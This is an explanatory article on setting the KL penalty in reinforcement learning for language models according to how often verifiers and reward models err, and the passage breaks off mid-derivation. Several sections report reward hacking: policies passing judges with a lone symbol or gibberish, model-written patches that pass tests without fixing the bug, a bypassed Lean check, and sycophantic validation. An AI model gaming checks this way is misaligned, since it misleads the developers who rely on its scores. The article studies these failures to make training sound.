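# Matching the KL penalty to the reliability of the reward in reinforcement learning for language models

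## The penalty that keeps a trained model near its reference

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and usually to imitate example answers. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make chat models more helpful and better at solving problems in maths and code. Because the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, a model trained against it for long enough can learn to score well in ways they don't want. A common precaution is to penalize the model for moving away from the version it started from. This is called a KL penalty because the movement is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers have to decide how strong to make the penalty.

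### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. First, the policy draws several responses to a prompt. Second, a scoring procedure gives each response a reward. Third, the rewards are converted into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the others to the same prompt. Fourth, an update to the model's weights makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. The next round samples from the updated policy.

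The group comparison comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

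Suppose two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question.

The reward can come from a *learned reward model*. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a model learned to predict their choices, and its output became the reward. The reward can also come from a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a key. A test suite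 runs a program the model wrote. A proof checker, such as Lean's, certifies that a formal proof establishes its statement. A judging model is another language model that reads the response and gives a verdict. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective has the same form in all these cases and only the source of the reward differs.

### Proxy reward and true reward

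Training maximizes a number, the *proxy reward*, that is meant to measure a quality, the *true reward*. Even the strictest verifiers leave a gap between the two. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that Lean certifies the proof of a formal statement but cannot check whether the statement captures the intended problem.

Human judgement is also a proxy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a model trained to summarize Reddit posts copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and human labelers preferred its output to summaries written by people in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o validated nearly anything a user told it. In *Lecture 9* of a course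 on post-training, Lambert recounts how a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings outweighed the main rewards. Although its offline benchmarks looked good, OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

*Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can earn high proxy scores on new prompts too, but those scores don't accurately measure the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could measure both rewards throughout training because they used one large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

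### Measuring drift with KL divergence

The *reference model* is the fixed model from which trainers measure the policy's drift, usually the one that training started from. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the reference model's. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all responses y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

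Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and pretend that only three responses exist. Response A works the product out and gets 408, which is right. Response B slips and gets 398. Response C also gets 398, but opens with a confident preamble that impresses the judging model. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose training has moved the policy to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Then

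KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.09 − 0.11 + 0.55 = 0.35 nats

Most of the total comes from C, whose probability has quadrupled. The order of the two models matters, and putting the reference model first gives 0.30 for the same pair. Language-model training normally puts the policy first, which is called reverse KL. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, that this version imposes a large penalty when the policy gives substantial probability to something the reference model would rarely write.

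A real model can produce too many responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the KL divergence from a sample. They let the policy write some responses, compute the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference model, and average the difference. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so small changes at each token can add up to many nats over a long response.

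### The objective and its exact optimum

The standard objective subtracts the drift, at a price, from the reward:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *penalty coefficient* β is the price of one nat in units of reward. For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximizes this objective:

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by Z. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result the reward-tilted reference.

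The formula can be proved by solving it for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second is largest when π equals q, because KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and uses the objective's strict concavity to show that the solution is unique.

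Now suppose the judging model correctly scores A at 1 and B at 0, but wrongly scores C at 2. The true reward for C is 0.

| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| B (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| C (wrong, overrated) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| KL from reference, nats | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
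| Mean true reward | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Halving β squares every multiplier. C's reference probability is multiplied by e², about 7.4, at β = 1 and by e⁴, about 55, at β = 0.5. Drift therefore grows quickly, with the KL roughly quadrupling at each halving in the table. The proxy reward improves at every step, but the true reward peaks at a β of about 1.8 and falls as β decreases further, which is a small example of overoptimization. As β approaches zero, C's probability approaches 1.

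Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs, to keep its scale consistent across training. The formula describes the optimal policy, which a real run may not reach. In a test with a known reward, they found a significant gap between their policies and the estimated optimum after two million training samples, and more training largely closed it.

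*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior belief about what a good response looks like, exp(reward/β) is the weight of the evidence, and q is the posterior. A large β therefore makes the evidence count for less.

### Ways to impose the limit

Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, subtracting β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each response's score before the update, with β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *DeepSeekMath* put it in the loss, the function that the optimizer differentiates. Its advantages come from the task reward alone, and the gradient of a separate KL term, with β at 0.04, updates the policy directly.

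The KL penalty has the same objective in theory whether it is placed in the reward or the loss. The two placements can behave very differently in practice because the program estimates the KL from samples, and differentiating a good estimate of the KL doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with two common estimators in both positions. The plain log-ratio gives the correct gradient when placed in the reward, where training was stable and produced the best models. In the loss, its expected gradient is zero, so it doesn't pull the model towards the reference at any β, and it adds noise that destabilized several runs. The lower-variance estimator that GRPO uses gave stable training in the loss, although its gradient there is biased. In the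 reward, it led to partial or complete collapse. The same β may therefore give a different penalty in a different codebase.

GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but leaves the KL term alone, so the effective penalty on a prompt, relative to the raw reward, is β times that standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and it shrinks on prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A nominal β of 0.04 is effectively 0.02 on a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 0.005 on one where a single response in 64 succeeds. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division.

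A *controller* adjusts β during training to keep the KL near a chosen target. Ziegler and colleagues introduced one because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. At each step, the controller computes the relative error (KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error. β therefore changes by at most 2% a step, rising when the KL is above the target and falling when it is below. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of about 24 tokens.

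With a *divergence budget*, written K, training maximizes expected reward subject to a KL of at most K nats. As long as the budget binds, the best policy is still a tilted reference, with β at whatever value makes the KL equal K. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.18 nats and a β of 1 select the same policy. The two methods differ when the reward changes, because larger reward gaps between responses lead to more drift under a fixed β but not under a fixed K.

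The crudest method is *early stopping*, which means training without a penalty, monitoring the KL or some trusted measure of quality, and keeping the model from before it got worse. This may work nearly as well as using a penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They likened the penalty's effect to early stopping, but warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

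### PPO's clipping is a different limit

PPO's clipping is easy to confuse with a reference penalty, but it limits the size of each step, not the total distance from the starting model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare the policy with the recent policy that generated the current batch of samples. They take the ratio of the two probabilities for each action (for a language model, each token) and clip it to a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once an update has made a rewarded token 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. But the next batch comes from the updated policy, and the band moves with it, so ten rounds of 20% growth would multiply a probability by about six.

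The confusion is understandable because PPO also has a version with a KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues tried a coefficient β that doubles when the KL of an update exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves when it falls below the target divided by 1.5. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar controller two years later, but the PPO version measures divergence from the previous policy instead of the reference. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best clipped version scored 0.82 on a normalized scale, the best adaptive penalty scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty between successive policies exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective if its coefficient varies from sample to sample in the right way.

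GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, uses both the clip and the reference penalty. Setting β to zero removes only the penalty, and the clip still slows drift from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues observed with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that periodically resets the reference model to the current policy, so the penalty limits only the drift since the last reset.

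### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also optimize against a reward without training the policy at all. *Best-of-n* selection draws n responses from the reference model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. This amounts to sampling from a new distribution, and researchers commonly give its divergence from the reference as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence from the reference is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. It grows only with the logarithm of n, and the formula makes best-of-n a convenient way to evaluate reward models.

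Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence and in general not equal to it. With two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without bound as n increases. In the three-response example, best-of-2 has a true KL of 0.14 nats against a formula value of 0.19. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is plausible for long free-form text but much less so for short answers.

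*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a hard KL budget, matching a budget of K nats with n = exp(K) samples, so three nats correspond to about 20 samples. This match holds for idealized optima, but Gao and colleagues found that actual reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to degrade it. A budget that suits one method should therefore not be reused for the other.

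### Errors in the reward

A verifier that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong response that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. Each has a rate: the share of wrong responses accepted, and the share of correct responses rejected. *Youden's index*, J, combines them:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the share of correct responses accepted minus the share of wrong responses accepted. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts everything or accepts at random has a J of 0. A negative J means that wrong responses pass more often than correct ones. Rad and colleagues base their analysis of GRPO on J because, in their model, its sign determines whether training moves the policy towards correct responses or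 away from them.

J does not distinguish between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one has a J of 0.8, and so does a checker that accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. J also does not show whether the mistakes are random or whether the same response fools the checker every time, as C does.

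The same example supports tying β to the reliability of the reward. If the judging model had correctly scored C at 0, loosening the penalty would always have raised the probability of the right answer, from 0.71 at β = 2 to 0.80 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.5. Overrating that one response undoes this benefit and makes β = 0.5 worse than no training. The Bayesian reading also supports a heavier penalty when the reward is less reliable, since weak evidence should move a prior less. But the example has only one kind of error, on a response that the policy can easily produce, and a heavy penalty also holds back the correct answer, so the example doesn't settle whether β should rise as the reward becomes less reliable.

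## Measuring how reliable the reward is

Setting β by the reliability of the reward requires measuring that reliability, and the training logs are not enough. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare two cases with the same prompts, policy and verifier. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. Because the verdicts are the same, training proceeds identically and leaves the same records, so no analysis of those records can tell the cases apart. Measuring the errors requires labels from a source other than the verifier.

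### The measuring procedure

1. Sample responses from the current policy, using the prompts and settings of the training run, and record the verifier's verdict on each.
2. Label a random subset for correctness by a method that does not share the verifier's weaknesses.
3. Estimate the false positive rate, the false negative rate and J, each with an interval.
4. Break the rates down by type of task and form of answer.
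5. Repeat at later checkpoints.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study publish such estimates for the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training.

People can supply the labels, but a strong model is a cheaper option, provided someone checks its labels against human ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 maths responses. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples for comparison, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, a labelling model can share a judging model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together were worth only about two independent votes. For code, trainers can run each program alongside a known-good solution and compare the results.

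Labelling accepted and rejected responses separately saves effort, but the results then need weighting by the size of each group. Suppose the verifier accepts 6,000 of 10,000 responses. Trainers label 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones, and find 4 wrong responses among the accepted and 20 correct ones among the rejected. These counts scale up to 120 wrong responses accepted and 400 correct ones rejected, so the batch holds 6,280 correct and 3,720 wrong responses. The false negative rate is 400/6,280, or 6.4%, the false positive rate is 120/3,720, or 3.2%, and J is 0.90.

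The raw shares in that sample, 2% and 10%, are easy to confuse with the error rates, which are different quantities. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a maths matcher were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, and calculating the false negative rate would also require the number of correct responses that the matcher accepted.

A verifier's failures on responses to the same prompt tend to occur together, so a sample is less informative than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight responses to one prompt. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 8,000 responses to 1,000 prompts would be about as informative as 1,700 independent ones. It is better to label more prompts than to label more responses per prompt, and to resample whole prompts when computing confidence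 intervals.

A single pair of error rates for the whole dataset can hide which tasks cause most of the reward errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one such pair from a small labelled set and leaves rates for individual prompts to future work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on faulty code tests, instead measured which tasks produced the false positives before training began.

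### Why a precise check can mislead

A verifier that accepts 95% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones has a J of 0.93. In 1,000 responses to prompts that the policy solves half the time, the verifier accepts on average 475 of the 500 correct responses and 10 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 98% of the rewarded responses are correct. On prompts that the policy solves 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts on average 9.5 of the 10 correct responses and about 20 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 32% of the rewarded responses are correct.

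| Policy's success rate | Correct, among accepted | Wrong, among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 32.4% | 99.9% |

On hard prompts, GRPO also gives a lone accepted response its largest advantage. Rejections, by contrast, become more trustworthy as prompts get harder. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures how often acceptances and rejections are correct for three types of verifier. With each type, a substantial fraction of accepted responses were wrong. When a model checked its own work, nearly all the responses it rejected were wrong.

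*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that are accepted. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate. Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds, so a value measured on one policy and set of prompts may not hold for others. If half the responses in an audit are correct, a precision of 99% and a recall of 95% imply a false positive rate of about 1%. On prompts with a 1% success rate, the same verifier would have a precision of about 50%.

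Small samples add to the problem. Suppose the figures of 95% and 2% came from a test in which the verifier accepted 190 of 200 correct responses and 4 of 200 wrong ones. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions near 0 or 1, puts the false positive rate between 0.8% and 5.0%. The interval for J is fairly narrow, at about 0.88 to 0.96. But at a 1% success rate, 55% of rewarded responses would be correct if the false positive rate were 0.8%, and only 16% if it were 5.0%. Measuring reliability on hard prompts therefore takes many more labels on wrong responses than estimating J does.

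### Maths answer matchers

Answer matchers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and tested three popular matchers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision was at least 0.99 on all four. Recall ranged from 0.78, for a simple string matcher on the hardest dataset, to 0.95. On a general-science dataset that includes physics and finance, the three matchers had recalls of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58. In a typical false negative, the model answered 45° and the answer key had π/4.

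A checker's configuration affects its reliability as much as the subject does. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and checked whether four matcher configurations still accepted them. Any rejection is an error by construction, so this method needs no labels. The study collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two configurations of the same library, math-verify, accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and they disagreed on half of the pairs. For the second configuration, 93% of the failures involved whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end of the answer. Two training runs with nominally the same checker can therefore have very different rewards. The acceptance rates don't translate directly into false negative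 rates in training, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

Xin also separates rejections from crashes. One matcher returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent answers, but all of those verdicts were correct. If a training program gives a crash zero reward, the policy receives the same signal as it would for a rejection, but the two problems need different fixes.

The same matcher wrongly accepted some answers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the correct value was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because its relative tolerance of 0.01% treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. The false positive rate over 1,287 of these tests was 16%, an average that hides the split at 10,000. The error is persistent, and breaking down the results by the size of the answer reveals it immediately.

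Checkers also reject natural answers that are correct. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each problem in a dataset of more than 250,000 maths problems, and counted a rejected response as correct only if two other models both labelled it correct. A manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. Ordinary language in the answer or the key caused more wrongful rejections than formatting or notation did. In one collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

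### Unit tests and software-engineering suites

Test suites can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, a model receives a bug report from a real software project and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. The tests cover only part of what is requested in the report, so a wrong patch can pass.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared each patch's behavior with that of the reference patch. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch, for example, set the required security variables only for the exact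 file names in the test. Some of the differences may be harmless. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. All of these rates are the share of tasks that a given attacker can fool, not the false positive rate for an ordinary policy, which may never try to fool the tests.

Comparing behaviour with the reference was essential, because when Rajan withheld the reference patch from the stronger attacker, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix itself.

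Auditing patches that have already passed their tests gives a better idea of what gets rewarded in training. Rajan did this for three public training datasets and a leaderboard. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing runs by frontier models on five benchmarks. For each run, a model wrote new tests for requirements that the patch might violate. A failure counted only if the reference solution passed the same test and a second model agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs were wrong.

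| Audit | Accepted patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% (interval 5.4–8.7%) |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 2.3% (interval 1.2–4.4%) |
| Rajan, DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
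| Yao and colleagues, DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |

The two DeepSWE figures differ by a factor of nearly 50. The audits covered different models and runs, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "wrong". Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two reviewing models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12. The 0.9% figure is therefore a lower bound. The reviewers in both audits were models. Even on the SWE-smith data, where the procedure was the same, a second reviewing model would have raised the rate from 6.9% to about 10%. An interval that reflects only sampling error understates this uncertainty.

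The opposite error, rejecting correct solutions, is also common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests required extra features. OpenAI chose tasks that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it later audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks, an automated pipeline flagged 200 as broken and human annotators identified 249.

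Adding tests can make a suite accept fewer wrong patches but reject more correct ones. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference patch. None of these audits labels a random sample of both accepted and rejected patches, so none of them can be used to estimate J for a code test suite.

### Judging models

Judging models can recognize equivalent answers that rules miss, but they can also accept more wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, for a J of 0.50. A rule-based matcher on the same problems had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%, for a J of 0.90. In another test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM showed nearly the opposite pattern from the judge, accepting 2.0% of wrong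 answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Its J of 0.59 was close to the judge's, but the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to spot.

Developers can combine the two kinds of check by sending a response to a judge only after a matcher rejects it. Huang and colleagues tested judges on these rejected responses. Six general-purpose models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had average precisions of 0.66 to 0.84 and recalls of 0.49 to 0.59. The best model trained specifically for verification had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. The combined systems kept a precision of about 0.95 or higher on every dataset because the matcher had already handled the easy cases.

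Those figures are for ordinary answers, and judges can do far worse on nonsense. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30% of answers made up of empty symbols, such as a single opening brace, and 62% of those that only claimed to explain an answer. xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each of the six main kinds. In a separate test that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time and GPT-4o 15% of the time. An audit of a judge should therefore report results on adversarial answers separately from results on ordinary ones, because a combined average would hide the difference.

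### Proof checkers

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof of a formal statement. Most of the risk is that the statement misrepresents the original problem. If the assumptions in a formalized problem contradict each other, any conclusion follows, so a trivial proof passes. If someone leaves out a necessary assumption, the statement may be false, in which case even a model that can solve the original problem can't earn a reward.

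In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings include empty statements, unprovable statements and loopholes in the surrounding software. These are possible faults, so their count can't be converted into a false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi also cite a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision is 84.5%, well below that of the maths matchers.

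The surrounding software can fail too. Rajan found one task in Terminal-Bench 4.1 that accepted a Lean proof after a custom command had switched off the kernel's type check. A proof checker needs one audit to measure whether people agree that each formal statement matches its problem, and another to test whether the program that calls Lean can be bypassed.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

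Sampling from the policy shows how often the verifier scores the policy's current responses too highly, but it gives little warning of verifier errors that the policy has not yet found. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that a single rare region of wrong scores can make a verifier unusable once training or another search procedure looks for high scores.

*Fuzzing* is a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts it to verifiers. The tester starts with tasks whose answers are known and generates faulty responses by category, such as contradictory answers, nearly correct numbers and programs that hard-code the visible test results. The verifier being tested and a stricter one then judge each response. Responses that only the first accepts point to missing checks, which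 the tester adds before trying new variations.

Ray demonstrated the method on verifiers with planted bugs. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured commands to other software) and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Those rates depend on the choice of bugs and test cases, so they are weak evidence about verifiers in use. The effects of individual repairs are more informative. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the maths false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. For code, refusing to count printed text as a result cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests brought it to zero.

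When Ray tried math-verify on 100 of the maths cases, it accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses and rejected none of 40 correct ones. The ten wrong responses it accepted contained the right value but lacked the marked final answer that the strict verifier required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter matcher rejected all ten, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. Interpreting a false positive rate of zero therefore requires knowing the share of inputs that the verifier could parse.

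Random search over a fixed pool of response templates found an exploit in the buggy maths verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all 100.

Another way to test a grader is to give it correct answers that have been deliberately corrupted. Rajan made 780 wrong outputs by scaling, shuffling, truncating or otherwise altering the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks. Five graders accepted wrong outputs, including one that accepted a table with the key values missing. An AI agent given an hour to attack each task had not fooled the grader on any of the four tasks it finished, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a grader is sound.

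### How error rates change as the policy improves

Precision rises as the policy solves more of its prompts, even if the error rates stay constant. The error rates can also change, because an improving policy writes different responses. Huang and colleagues ran one matcher on several models' responses and found lower recall for the stronger models, averaging 0.92 for two long-reasoning models. Strong models solve harder problems, whose answers take forms the matcher's rules don't recognize.

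There is less evidence from inside training runs. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, about 20% of responses were wrongly rejected during training. The share of prompts with at least one such rejection rose to 47% for one model and 51% for another. This share is cumulative and can only rise, so the increase doesn't show that the false negative rate went up.

False positives can rise much more sharply. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without a reference answer. As the models it judged got stronger, the share of wrong responses it accepted rose from 32% to 83%, though this comparison used different models, not checkpoints of one training run. Its false negative rate was 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. In a medical training run with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. For verifiers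 that have a reference answer or a test suite, Gupta and Joshi treat such drift as a hypothesis, and in the leaky-test experiment false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

Huang and colleagues give the clearest case of an audit going out of date. They fine-tuned a small judging model, which raised its precision on a fixed test from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it in training and had GPT-4o label responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The judge's scores agreed with GPT-4o's until about step 450, when the judge's rose sharply and GPT-4o's did not. The policy had learned to pass the judge with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. With xVerify-3B as the judge, the gap between its scores and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004. The labels at each checkpoint revealed this difference between the judges, which a fixed test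 of ordinary answers would not have predicted.

### What the accuracy of a learned reward model tells

A learned reward model gives a score rather than a pass-or-fail judgment, so it has no false positive rate until someone chooses a threshold. *Noise-corrected GRPO* sets one so that it can apply its binary error rates to reward models. Developers more often report *held-out accuracy*, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, measured on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Low accuracy is a good reason to distrust the reward, while high accuracy shows that the model ranks responses well when they resemble those in the test.

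A reward model's accuracy on pairs from the reference model does not show that it will rank responses correctly once the policy has moved. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reward model correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks C above A. Among pairs from the reference model that contain A and a wrong response, the wrong response is B three times out of four, so accuracy is 75%. With the same reward model, accuracy on such pairs from the optimal policy is 29% at β = 1, and only 5% at β = 0.5 because C has almost replaced B.

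Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. If the reward model gave C a score of 20 instead of 2, it would still rank 75% of the reference model's pairs correctly. But even at β = 2, the optimal policy would then choose C more than 99% of the time, compared with 17% before.

Published comparisons also show that a reward model's accuracy is loosely connected to its usefulness in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but trained better policies. In another study they cite, rephrasing a policy's responses without changing their content removed 43% of its gain in reward. Held-out accuracy can help a developer choose which reward models to try, but choosing β or a divergence budget also requires fresh comparisons of the policy's responses as training changes it, including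 some between the highest-scoring ones.

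## Calculating the penalty from the kind and rate of error

Once an audit has produced error rates, a trainer can work out what they imply for the penalty. Let β be the coefficient that would suit a perfect reward. It is above zero only if drift is costly in itself, for instance because the model loses other skills. The aim is to maximize

expected true reward − β × KL

while training on the observed reward. The coefficient c that achieves this depends on whether the errors are redrawn at each check or persist. The values of c below are elementary derivations from published models of error, not settings that the papers recommend.

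### Random flips call for a smaller coefficient

Suppose a verifier's verdicts flip at random, with a fresh draw each time it checks a response. Write f for its false positive rate and n for its false negative rate. With a true reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, one line covers both cases:

expected observed reward = f + J × true reward

A true reward of 0 gives f, and a true reward of 1 gives f + (1 − f − n), which is 1 − n. Both *Noise-corrected GRPO* and Gupta and Joshi use this formula. Training on the observed reward with coefficient c therefore maximizes

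f + J × expected true reward − c × KL

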